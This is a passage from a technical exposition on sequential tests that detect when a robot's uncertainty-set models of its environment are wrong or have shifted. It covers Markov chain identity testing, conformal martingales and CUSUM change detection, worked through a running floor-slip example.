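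If the monitor is meant to protect that guarantee, it should test the step-by-step set, because an alarm about clusters would make the robot give up a policy that is still safe. At each step, the monitor bets against the permitted slip chance nearest to its prediction, and it makes no bet when the prediction lies inside the interval. On the original wet floor, its wealth is the same as under universal inference while the predictions stay above 0.10, so the alarm again comes near step 44.

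An agent that learns which model is right needs the fixed-model test. Suppose the robot whose slips cluster has learned a slip chance of $1/6$ and can move to the carpet at any step by giving up 0.2 points. It expects to lose only 0.17 points on the next floor step, so it stays on the floor even just after a slip, when the true expected loss is 0.5. Its worst-case guarantee still holds, but the learned model underestimates the loss just after a slip, when the robot should move to the carpet.

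A designer can also run both tests and give each half of the allowance. The thresholds then rise from 100 to 200, which delays an alarm on the wet floor by four or five steps. If only the fixed-model test raised an alarm, the robot should stop relying on what it has learned and return to the pessimistic policy. An alarm from the step-by-step test would mean that the pessimistic policy has lost its guarantee too.

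## How much can one continuous run of experience reveal?

So far the robot has walked on one kind of floor, so every step tested the same slip chance. In a real building, the models may be right about most places and wrong about a few, and a step in the hall provides no evidence about the slip chance in the kitchen. The robot also gets only one run. It can't go back to the start for a fresh sample, and each state it reaches depends on the one before.

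Under a fixed policy, the robot's states form a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Some errors in a model of such a chain cannot be detected from a single run, however long it is. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, give an example with seven states. In the true chain, four states form a square and three form a separate triangle, and each step goes to a random neighbour. The model has the same triangle but also allows moves along the diagonals of the square. A run that starts in the triangle never leaves it, so it can never show that the model is wrong about the square.

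### Grouping steps by where they began

One way to deal with dependence is to wait between observations until the earlier state no longer matters. The mixing time is the number of steps after which, from any starting point, the total variation distance between the state's distribution and its long-run distribution is at most 1/4. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the robot switches between two rooms with probability 0.01 at each step, the mixing time is 35 steps. A monitor that kept only every 35th step would discard 97 percent of its data.

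It is better to group the steps by their starting state. By the Markov property, the outcomes of the first $k$ visits to a state are independent draws from the same distribution, even if the visits come in bursts, provided the designer chooses $k$ in advance. For example, suppose a slip leaves the robot in a room and a firm step takes it out. If an analyst keeps only the runs in which the robot was still in the room after nine steps, all nine steps in those runs were slips, whatever the slip probability.

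The classical chi-square test uses this grouping. Let $N_i$ be the number of visits to state $i$ and $N_{ij}$ the number of times that state $j$ came next. For a reference model $P$, the test computes

$$X^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\big(N_{ij}-N_iP(i,j)\big)^2}{N_iP(i,j)}$$

and rejects the model if the sum is too large. Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett (2019), in *Testing Markov Chains Without Hitting*, trace the study of such problems to work published between 1951 and 1961, and note that its results hold only as the number of observations tends to infinity.

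The chi-square limit can be inaccurate for a state with few visits. Suppose the robot slips on nine of its first 30 steps in a room, and the model's slip probability is 0.10. The model predicts three slips, so $X^2$ is $36/3+36/27\approx13.3$. Under the chi-square distribution, a value at least this large has a probability of 0.00026. The exact probability is 0.0020, nearly eight times as high, so a monitor that relied on the approximation would raise more false alarms than its designer intended.

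### The same chain, or at least ε away

Since 2017, computer scientists have looked for guarantees that hold for runs of finite length. In their version of the problem, called identity testing, the tester is given a reference chain and one run of an unknown chain. It must, with a stated probability (often 2/3), accept if the two chains are identical and reject if their distance is more than $\varepsilon$. If the distance is positive but below $\varepsilon$, either answer is allowed.

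Testing whether a distribution matches a known one takes less data than learning it. For independent draws with $K$ possible outcomes, about $\sqrt K/\varepsilon^2$ observations are enough to detect a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, while learning the distribution to within that distance takes about $K/\varepsilon^2$. With 10,000 outcomes, testing takes about one hundredth as much data as learning.

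In *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) run one such test for each state. They define the distance between two chains as the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the chains' next-state distributions. The reference chain must be ergodic, meaning that after some fixed number of steps every state is possible from every start. The unknown chain can be any Markov chain. The tester rejects the reference chain at once if any state gets less than half, or more than one and a half times, the visits expected under that chain.

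An error in any state counts in full toward this distance, however rarely the chain visits that state. If a room's slip chance is 0.30 instead of 0.10, the chains are at least 0.20 apart, whether the robot spends half its time there or a thousandth. Rarely visited states instead increase the required length of the run, which is proportional to $1/\pi_\star$, where $\pi_\star$ is the long-run share of steps that the reference chain spends in its rarest state.

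Daskalakis and colleagues use a distance that reflects how easily one can tell whole runs apart. The distance between chains $P$ and $Q$ is $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $\sqrt{P(i,j)\,Q(i,j)}$. The similarity of the two chains' distributions over runs of length $\ell$, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no run is possible under both, shrinks roughly like $\rho^{\,\ell}$. For slip chances of 0.10 and 0.30, $\rho$ is about 0.967, so the similarity is about 0.51 after 20 steps and 0.03 after 100.

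Their tester is for symmetric chains, in which a move from $i$ to $j$ is as likely as a move from $j$ to $i$. It decides at random how many outcomes to collect from each state, takes the first that occur and passes them to a test for independent data. It therefore has to visit every state, so the length of the run depends on the hitting time, which is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. In the two-room example, the hitting time is 100 steps.

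Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett removed the dependence on hitting time. Their algorithm divides the states into groups that are well connected inside and poorly connected to the rest, plus one leftover group that the chain leaves quickly. It then tests any well-connected group for which the run contains enough data. One group is enough because two chains that are far apart must differ in every well-connected group. Suppose a building has two wings, and the robot leaves the east wing on only one in 1,000 of the steps it takes there. If the model is right about the east wing, the distance is at most 0.001, even if every probability for the west wing is wrong.

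The tester needs no data from the west wing because the distance gives errors there very little weight, but this also means a monitor can miss those errors. To detect them, the designer would have to set $\varepsilon$ below 0.001. The required run grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, which would then exceed $10^{12}$. The earlier tester could need a far shorter run, since its run length grows with $1/\varepsilon$ plus a term for the hitting time.

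Symmetry is also a severe restriction, because a symmetric chain spends the same share of time in every state it can reach. Even the robot's slips don't form a symmetric chain, since under the 0.10 model the chance of going from a firm step to a slip is 0.10 and the chance of going back is 0.90. The chain is still reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each move as often as the opposite move. Fried and Wolfer (2021), in *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains*, extend the method to reversible chains, provided that each state's long-run share of time under the unknown chain is within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon/2$ of its share under the reference chain.

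The wet floor fails this condition. The distance is 0.033, so the condition allows the shares to differ by less than 2 percent, but the robot slips three times as often as the model predicts. Fried and Wolfer note that the condition is unnecessary if the tester has an upper limit on the mixing times of both chains. For independent slips the mixing time is one step, so a tester given that limit could handle the wet floor.

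In the table, $K$ is the number of states, and the lengths leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Chains | Distance | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfer and Kontorovich | Ergodic reference, any unknown chain | Largest total variation distance at any state | $\frac{1}{\pi_\star}\max\big(\frac{\sqrt K}{\varepsilon^2},\ \text{mixing time}\big)$ |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Symmetric | $1-\rho$ | $\text{hitting time}+\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$ |
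| Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett | Symmetric | $1-\rho$ | $\frac{K}{\varepsilon^4}$ |
| Fried and Wolfer | Reversible, with similar long-run shares | $1-\rho$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4\pi_\star}$ |

In all four results, the required length depends on the reference chain and on $\varepsilon$, but not on the unknown chain. A designer can therefore work out in advance roughly how the run must grow with the size of the building. The formulas omit constants, so they are unsuitable for predicting an actual alarm time.

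### Multiplying the evidence

An agent that chooses actions needs a separate account for each state-action pair, since walking and running through the same room may have different slip chances. Before each step, the monitor bets on the next state, given the current state and action, and updates the wealth of that pair alone. The total evidence against a model $P$ is the product over all pairs,

$$M_n(P)=\prod_{s,a}M_n^{s,a}(P).$$

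The product is valid even though multiplying evidence usually requires independence and the visits are not independent. A slip in one room may determine which room the robot enters next. But only one factor changes at each step, and if $P$ is true, its multiplier averages 1 whatever happened before. The expected next value of the product is therefore its current value. This is all that Ville's inequality requires, so the agent may even change its policy during the run.

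Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, use such a product, with one factor for each state, to test a whole set of chains. For each model in the set, their monitor adds up the divergences between the observed frequencies and the model's probabilities, weighted by the number of visits. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these sums exceeds $\ln(1/\alpha)$ plus an allowance for having fitted the frequencies to the data. They prove that, for a compact set, the average delay approaches

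$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{d(P^*,\mathcal P)}$$

as $\alpha$ goes to 0, and that no test that is certain to raise an alarm eventually can do better to leading order. This is the limit for independent observations again, with the divergence at each state now weighted by the share of steps spent there.

The test was also applied to an agent that takes actions, in a simulated task called Mountain Car. The set contained all models whose transition probabilities are linear in a given list of features, and the agent chose its actions at random. The evidence against the set grew steadily whether the list had three, five or seven features. It grew fastest with three, which gave the most restrictive set.

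At ordinary values of $\alpha$, the allowance for fitting can matter more than the limit. For the robot on the wet floor, with a slip and a firm step as the two states, the test would raise an alarm after about 93 steps, compared with 44 for the Krichevsky-Trofimov bet. With 100 states, the allowance is at least 9,900 nats, because the test fits 99 free probabilities for each state. At 0.154 nats per step, the evidence would take more than 60,000 steps to exceed that allowance. The allowance may be larger than necessary, since Sethi and colleagues saw no false alarms in one experiment with $\alpha=0.05$. A designer who knows that only the slip chances are uncertain can avoid most of the allowance by estimating one number per room instead of 99.

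### A slippery room

Suppose the robot spends 5 percent of its steps in a room with a slip chance of 0.30, and the slip chance everywhere else is within the interval from 0.05 to 0.10. Steps elsewhere add nothing to the distance, which is $0.05\times0.154\approx0.0077$ nats per step. With $\alpha=0.01$, the minimum average delay is $4.61/0.0077\approx600$ steps. The robot still needs 30 steps in the room, but it takes 20 steps overall to get each one. If the monitor has to learn the slip chance in the room, it needs 44 steps there, or about 880 steps overall.

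These figures assume that the monitor counts slips in the room separately. Counting them across the whole building could hide the error, as pooling did with rubber and tile. If the slip chance elsewhere is 0.05, the robot slips on $0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.30=6.25$ percent of all steps. That is well inside the interval, so the evidence would never build up. If the slip chance elsewhere is 0.10, the overall rate is 11 percent, and the minimum delay is the 8,500 steps found earlier for a slip chance of 0.11.

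The monitor has no advance information about which room is slippery. If the building has 20 rooms and the robot visits them equally often, the monitor could keep 20 accounts and raise an alarm when any one of them reached 100, but the false-alarm probability could then be as high as 20 percent. Averaging the accounts and multiplying them are both valid alternatives. If the monitor averages them, one account has to reach 2,000 on its own, which takes about 65 visits to the slippery room, or 1,300 steps. If it multiplies them, the 19 ordinary rooms reduce the product, because each of their accounts shrinks while the monitor estimates a slip chance that was in the set all along. The alarm then comes after about 460 visits to the slippery room, or 9,200 steps.

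The product is better when the error is everywhere. If all 20 rooms were wet, the product would reach 100 after about 11 visits to each room, or 220 steps, while the average would typically need several times as many steps. The monitor can run both and average the results.

The order of the visits matters too. If the robot passes through the slippery room one step at a time, the 30 visits are spread over about 600 steps. Suppose instead that it stays there for 50 steps on average and then spends an average of 950 elsewhere, which is still 5 percent of its time in the room. If it starts in the room, it has its evidence after 30 steps in more than half of runs. In the rest it leaves too early, and because each absence lasts 950 steps on average, the average over all runs is still 600. If it starts elsewhere, it needs another 950 steps on average to reach the room, for a total of about 1,550.

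### One reference chain is not a set

The identity tests in the table compare the unknown chain with one known chain. So does the test in *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025), which adapts the length of the run to the unknown chain. An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models, and testing only a grid of them can wrongly reject the whole set. Suppose the grid has slip chances of 0.05, 0.06 and so on up to 0.10, and the true chance is 0.075. Every model on the grid is then slightly wrong, and an identity test may reject a slightly wrong model, so all six tests could reject even though the true model is in the set.

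Sethi and colleagues' work is an exception, but the monitor must find the smallest sum over the whole set after every step. This is manageable if the set is convex. For other sets, they leave open whether a test can be both quick to compute and quick to detect an error.

The shape of the set also affects what a run can contradict. If the models let each room have its own slip chance between 0.05 and 0.10, they allow a rate of 0.05 in one room and 0.10 in another. If they instead assume one unknown slip chance for the whole building, those rates contradict every model. The single rate that fits best is about 0.075, and with equal time in both rooms the minimum average detection delay is about 1,000 steps.

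Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study agents whose uncertainty sets contain such links between states. Their agent follows the best policy for the worst-case model while running a sequential test of that model. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer and have a smaller chance of a false alarm. On average, the agent's total reward never falls more than a constant below what it would earn at the guaranteed worst-case rate, while the shortfall of an agent that only learns can keep growing.

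This test can raise an alarm even when the set is correct. The robot's worst-case model has a slip chance of 0.10, so a dry floor with a slip chance of 0.05 would also trigger the alarm, after at least 280 steps on average. Wang and Si assume throughout that the true model is in the set.

The results on run length also require that the robot return to the relevant states repeatedly and that the monitor see the full state. A robot that falls down a staircase on its first visit provides only one observation. If the robot's sensors can't tell whether a room is wet or dry, outcomes that follow the same visible state are no longer independent. Betting against a model that ignores the water is still valid, because the model makes a definite prediction for each step. But Sethi and colleagues list tests for chains with hidden states as an open problem, so their formula for the delay doesn't cover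 a robot with such sensors.

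## What can be tested when the models give no usable probabilities?

Universal inference needs models that give a probability to every observation, and many learned models don't. The networks in MOReL predict a single next state, and a physics simulator can produce outcomes without a formula for their probabilities. A monitor can still measure such a model's errors, for instance the distance between where the robot's foot was predicted to land and where it landed. Conformal methods rank these errors against one another and bet on the ranks.

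### Betting on ranks

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution, such as slips with a constant chance of 0.30, are exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary. If a coin toss each morning decides whether the floor will be wet or dry all day, the day's slips are exchangeable, even though an early slip makes later ones more likely.

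A conformal test martingale is a running bet against exchangeability. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, trace the idea to work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 2003. At step $n$ the monitor does four things:

1. It gives the new observation a score $v_n$, such as the size of the prediction error, by a rule fixed in advance.
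2. It ranks the score among all scores so far and computes the p-value
$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: v_i>v_n\}+u_n\,\#\{i\le n: v_i=v_n\}}{n},$$
where $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
3. It multiplies its wealth by $h(p_n)$, where the betting function $h$ averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.
4. It raises an alarm if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$.

If the scores are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank, so $p_n$ is uniform. The successive p-values are also independent. The bet is therefore fair, and Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm probability to $\alpha$.

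*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a classical betting function, $h(p)=\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ this is $1/(2\sqrt p)$, so the bet gains when $p$ is below one quarter. Suppose the robot has recorded 19 errors on a dry floor, all below 3 cm, and then enters a patch so slippery that every step slides. For simplicity, let every $u_n$ be 0.5.

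| Step on the patch | Error (cm) | Larger errors so far | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.025 | 3.16 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0.024 | 3.24 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.068 | 1.91 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.065 | 1.96 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.188 | 1.15 | 44.4 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.020 | 3.54 | 157 |

With $\alpha=0.01$, the alarm comes at the sixth step.

### When new scores begin to look normal

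The error on the fifth step is larger than any error on the dry floor, but it adds almost nothing to the wealth because the comparison pool already contains four larger errors from the same patch. Because of this test-time contamination, the robot's errors look more ordinary the longer it stays on the patch. If it had recorded only nine errors on the dry floor beforehand, the wealth would typically peak at about 67 after 19 steps on the patch and then shrink, so the monitor might never raise an alarm.

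If the floor was slippery from the first step, everything in the pool comes from the slippery floor, so there is no change to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports that even when a shift came shortly after deployment and cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent, only a small fraction of conformal martingales detected it.

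Keeping the pool fixed would remedy this, but the bet would no longer be fair. Against the 19 dry errors alone, each step on the patch would have a p-value of about 0.025, and the wealth would reach 100 after four steps. However, if those 19 errors happened to be unusually small, ordinary errors would keep ranking high, and the wealth would grow even though nothing had changed.

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep the reference fixed and charge each bet for this risk. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the $n$ reference scores that are no larger than the new score. The monitor chooses a bet $\eta$ between $-1$ and 1 and multiplies its wealth by

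$$1+\kappa\big(\eta(\hat p-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\,\epsilon\big),\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale factor that keeps the multiplier from going negative. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reference sample is accurate enough that every $\hat p$ lies within $\epsilon$ of its true value. Given such a sample, no bet gains on average while the data stay the same. The overall false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\delta$, so a designer who wants 1 percent in total could set both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.005.

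This correction makes the change in the robot's slip rate slow to detect. If the reference comes from a floor with a slip chance of 0.05 and the monitor breaks ties at random, the average $\hat p$ on the wet floor is 0.625. That is only 0.125 above one half, because 70 percent of steps are still firm. A bet can gain only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.125, which requires about 190 reference steps. Even with 1,000 reference steps, the alarm would typically need more than 200 steps on the wet floor, compared with 44 for universal inference.

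### The exact odds of the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the charge with exact odds. The $n$ reference scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps. If a new score has already fallen into a gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next score is more likely to fall there too. They prove that, if nothing has changed, the $t$-th new score falls into gap $j$ with probability

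$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. With 19 reference errors, the chance that the first new error exceeds them all is 1/20. If it does, the chance for the second is 2/21, then 3/22 and 4/23. Four in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,855. Treating the ranks as independent would give 1 in 160,000 and overstate the evidence 18 times.

A bet at these odds keeps the false-alarm probability below $\alpha$ on average over reference samples, with no separate $\delta$. In nine simulated settings taken from Shaer and colleagues, with 1,000 reference scores, the new test needed 10 to 23 percent fewer observations than the older one to detect 80 percent of the changes. The gap was far larger with small reference samples. On corrupted photographs with 30 reference images, the new test reached 80 percent detection after 23 images and the older one after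 3,757.

Both tests can miss a change in the spread of the scores if they bet only on whether ranks are high or low. When Kuang and Xia increased the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 1.5 and kept the mean the same, each test detected the change in at most a few of the 1,000-observation runs. A bet on whether ranks are near the ends or the middle detected it in almost every run. A robot that scores the size of its errors and ignores their direction would avoid this problem, since a wider spread makes the errors larger.

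No betting rule can make up for a small reference sample. Unlimited new data would show exactly how the floor behaves now, but the reference sample is the only evidence of how it behaved before. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test controls false alarms for every distribution, its detection probability is limited by how well the two floors could be distinguished using the reference sample alone. If the chance of slipping is 0.05 per step in the reference sample and 0.30 on a wet floor, then with 20 reference steps and $\alpha=0.01$ the limit is 75 percent, however long the monitor runs. With 50 reference steps, it is above 99 percent.

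### Changes after a long quiet period

A fixed reference prevents contamination, but the wealth can still shrink for thousands of steps before a change. No bet gains on average during that time, and Shaer and colleagues' test also subtracts the charge at every bet. The monitor then has to recover the lost wealth after the change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this effect with 1,000 reference scores, $\alpha=0.05$ and a change of one standard deviation in the mean. The older test's median delay was 24 observations when the change was present from the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 ordinary observations.

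Their own version splits the initial money among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until then, then divides it among cash, a bet on higher ranks and a bet on lower ranks, and adjusts the mix according to what has paid off. The shares add up to one, so the combined bet is still fair. The bettor that starts just after the change has lost nothing by then. But later starters get smaller shares, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

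The designer has to choose only $\alpha$ and $\delta$. The older test also needed a smoothing constant, a limit on bet sizes, a threshold below which it placed no bet, and a warm-up period. When changes came after 4,000 ordinary observations, the new version detected 90 percent of them within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the older test. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for the new version and 245 for the older test. When no ordinary observations came before the change, the methods were about equally fast on simulated data. For a robot that runs for months, memory may be the obstacle, because the amount needed grows with the square of the number of steps.

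Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the original conformal martingale has the same weakness. In one of their examples, the delay grows to at least about 9 percent of the time before the change, so a change after a million steps would go unnoticed for at least about 90,000 more. Their own test keeps the growing pool, but restarts its bets and learns the scoring rule from the data. Keeping the pool does little harm when the change comes late, because 100 wet steps after 4,000 dry ones make up only 2.4 percent of it. They prove that the test's delay is the shortest possible to leading order if the observations are independent and the change comes late.

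They also calculate how much a poor score delays detection. Reducing an observation to a score can lower the divergence between the old and new distributions but can't raise it, and a lower divergence means a longer delay. The divergence stays the same only if the score preserves the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. A designer whose models give no probabilities can't calculate that ratio and has to learn it or guess.

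### Changes that the agent can tolerate

Conformal tests react to any change that affects the ranks, including harmless ones. Suppose 80 of the robot's 100 reference steps were on rubber and 20 were on tile, where errors are larger. If half the steps on a new route are on tile, errors will rank higher than before, even though the robot's model is still just as accurate on each surface.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by weighting each earlier score in the ranking by how common its conditions are now relative to before. For the robot, a reference step on rubber would get a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and one on tile a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The weighted p-values are uniform again as long as the errors on each surface follow the same distribution as before.

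WATCH runs a second, unweighted martingale on the inputs alone and starts the reweighting when this martingale detects a change in the mix of inputs. If the weighted test raises an alarm but the input test has detected no change, Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. In their example, a model predicts sepsis from a patient's age. A moderate increase in young adults, who are well represented in the training data, should not trigger an alarm, but a new microbe that is especially severe in children should.

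Reweighting works only if the old data cover the new conditions, as Hennhöfer and colleagues make explicit. For example, data from steps on rubber and tile can't be reweighted to show what happens on ice. If the overlap is small, a few old scores get most of the weight and the test becomes unreliable. The weights are also usually estimated, so the false-alarm guarantee is no longer exact.

When there are only a few known conditions, the monitor can rank each score among earlier scores from the same condition. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) does this for labelled data, using one martingale to detect changes within each label and another to detect changes in the mix of labels.

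### A shift is different from a contradiction

None of these tests uses the uncertainty set. They compare new data with old data, and this comparison can give a different answer from a test of the set, whose slip chances run from 0.05 to 0.10:

| Slip chance in the reference | Slip chance now | Does the set contain the truth now? | Conformal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes | Can raise an alarm |
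| 0.30 | 0.07 | Yes | Can raise an alarm |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | No | Stays silent, except for false alarms |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | No | Can raise an alarm |

In the first row, the floor has become damp in a way the designers allowed for. With a large enough reference, a good bet could raise an alarm after about 220 steps on average, and the robot might give up a policy that is still safe. In the second row, the alarm comes because the floor has dried. The third row is the most dangerous because the robot's pessimistic guarantee was never valid and the new data look just like the reference.

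A conformal alarm is more informative if its reference data are the test walks the designers used to build the interval. The alarm then shows that those walks no longer represent the floor, which removes the reason for trusting the interval, even if it happens to contain the new chance of slipping.

Ordinary movement also causes problems. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time usually depend on earlier data, which breaks exchangeability. Suppose the robot alternates between a hall with a slip chance of 0.05 and a tiled room with a slip chance of 0.10, and stays about 100 steps in each. Nothing in the building changes, and both values are in the set. But the slips come in clusters, so an adaptive bet can profit from their order. A robot that learns to walk faster also changes the distribution of its errors.

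Ranking scores separately for each state-action pair restores exchangeability if the environment is a fixed Markov decision process. The monitor could multiply the resulting accounts if the bets used likelihoods, but it should not do so when they use ranks. Rank bets are guaranteed to be fair only if nothing but the ranks is observed, and the robot's route depends on the outcomes themselves. Dividing $\alpha$ among the accounts is safer, but each account must then reach a higher threshold and needs its own stock of earlier scores.

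### Scoring by the best model in the set

One way to bring the set back in is to score each outcome by its distance from the closest prediction of any model,

$$v_t=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\,|y_t-f_P(s_t,a_t)|,$$

where $f_P$ is model $P$'s prediction and $y_t$ is what happened. Suppose the robot has two models, one that predicts steps of 50 cm on a dry floor and one that predicts 46 cm on a damp floor. Real steps vary symmetrically around the right value by about a centimetre. If the monitor scored only the dry model's errors, a move to the damp floor would trigger an alarm. The smaller of the two errors has the same distribution on both floors, so the move provides no evidence. On ice, where steps average 40 cm, the smaller error rises to about 6 cm and the wealth grows quickly.

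This fixes the first row of the table for the two-model robot, but it does not help with slips. The best model after a slip is the one with a slip chance of 0.10, and after a firm step it is the one with a slip chance of 0.05. If the score is the surprise under the best model, it is 2.30 after a slip and 0.05 after a firm step, so it shows only whether the robot slipped. If the slip rate changes from 0.05 to 0.10, the high score still becomes twice as frequent.

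Scoring longer blocks helps only partly. Suppose the monitor scores each block of 40 steps by the number of slips beyond four, which is the average number when the slip chance is 0.10. The score is above zero in 5 percent of blocks if the slip chance is 0.05, but in 37 percent if it is 0.10. The test can still detect the permitted change between 0.05 and 0.10, though it has fewer scores to use.

The problem in the third row also remains. If the robot collected its reference on ice, every score in the pool is about 6 cm, so another error of 6 cm looks normal. Ranks can show whether the fit to the set has become worse, but they can't show whether it was ever good. A fixed limit on the score could detect a fit that was poor from the start, but choosing the limit requires knowing how large the errors would be if some model in the set were right.

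If the models can generate outcomes, as a simulator can, the monitor can use those outcomes as the reference. Before each real step, it simulates $K$ outcomes from model $P$ for the same state and action, then ranks the real outcome's score among the simulated scores. If $P$ is true, all $K+1$ outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever happened earlier. The ranks therefore give a fair bet against $P$ even along a trajectory, and contamination cannot occur because each step has a fresh reference. The smallest wealth over all the models is an e-process for the fixed-model set, as with likelihoods, so the monitor can detect a set that was wrong from the start.

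This takes $K$ simulations per model at every step, and using ranks limits how much evidence one step can provide. With $K = 19$, a single real outcome can multiply the wealth by at most 20, so even an event that every model rules out has to happen twice before the wealth can pass 100. If the set contains infinitely many models, the monitor can simulate only some of them, so it may wrongly reject the whole set, just as it may when it tests only a grid of slip chances.

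## How long does detection take for a given rate of false alarms?

Most of the delays so far are for a floor that was wet from the first step. Suppose instead that the robot walks 1,000 steps on a dry floor with a slip chance of 0.05, and then a pipe bursts and the slip chance jumps to 0.30. A universal-inference bet that has been running since the first step needs about 500 wet steps to reach 100, compared with 44 if the floor had been wet all along. The dry steps count in favour of the set, and the overall slip frequency stays below 0.10 for the first 250 wet steps. Discarding the dry steps would speed up detection, but the monitor has no direct information about when they ended.

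### Page's procedure

The classical solution is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Assume for now that the monitor knows both slip chances, 0.10 before the change and 0.30 after it. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logarithm of the probability of outcome $x$ after the change, divided by its probability before. The monitor keeps a score $W_n$ that starts at zero and follows

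$$W_n=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\},$$

and it raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. For the robot, this is the earlier running score of the evidence for 0.30 over 0.10, except that it never falls below zero. On the dry floor it therefore stays close to zero, however long the robot walks. On the wet floor it still rises by 0.154 per step on average.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with normally distributed observations whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. In the sample run, a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 observations after it occurs. A threshold of 1 would have triggered a false alarm at observation 112.

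Raising the threshold reduces false alarms much faster than it lengthens the delay. Each time the score returns to zero, the monitor in effect starts a new bet with one unit of money. If the slip chance is still 0.10, Ville's inequality gives each bet a chance of at most $e^{-b}$ of ever growing to $e^b$. On average, at least $e^b$ bets must start before one succeeds, and each takes at least one step. The mean time to a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length and which $\gamma$ will stand for here, is therefore at least $e^b$. So a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is high enough, and after the change the score needs about

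$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

steps to reach it, where $D$ is the divergence from the new distribution to the old one.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, to leading order as $\gamma$ grows, no monitor with the same $\gamma$ can have a shorter delay than CUSUM. He measured delay as its average for the worst possible change time and earlier observations. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the score is zero. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for every $\gamma$, if the observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known.

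For the robot, allowing one false alarm per 10,000 steps gives a detection delay of $9.21/0.154\approx60$ steps, and allowing one per million gives about 90. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 15 steps to the delay. These figures assume a sudden jump to 0.30, and a gradual change is harder to detect.

The threshold $\ln\gamma$ is also higher than necessary. With $b=9.21$ and a slip chance of 0.10, the mean time to a false alarm is roughly 140,000 steps, because the score usually jumps past the threshold and most bets last longer than one step. A designer who computed this time could lower the threshold to about 6.5, which gives one false alarm per 10,000 steps and a delay of about 40 steps. A monitor that isn't given the new slip chance has to estimate it, which lengthens the delay. If it starts a Krichevsky-Trofimov bet at every step, with a threshold of 10,000, the delay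 is about 76 steps instead of 60.

### Rare false alarms, or probably none at all

A long average run length is a weaker guarantee than the one in the earlier sections, where $\alpha$ limited the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that a monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1, because any chance of never raising one would make the average infinite. At one step per second, the first false alarm comes after less than three hours on average if the average run length is 10,000 steps, and after about 12 days if it is a million.

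Early false alarms can also be common even when the average run length is long. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm on the first step half the time, and otherwise waits 20,000 steps, has an average run length of about 10,000. For CUSUM with threshold $\ln\gamma$, the chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ steps is at most $m/\gamma$, because at most $m$ bets can have started by step $m$ and each has a chance of at most $1/\gamma$ of causing a false alarm.

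Designers who know how long the robot will operate can choose $\gamma$ to limit the chance of any false alarm over its lifetime. For a lifetime of a million steps, $\gamma=10^8$ keeps that chance below 1 percent, and the delay is about 120 steps no matter when the floor becomes wet.

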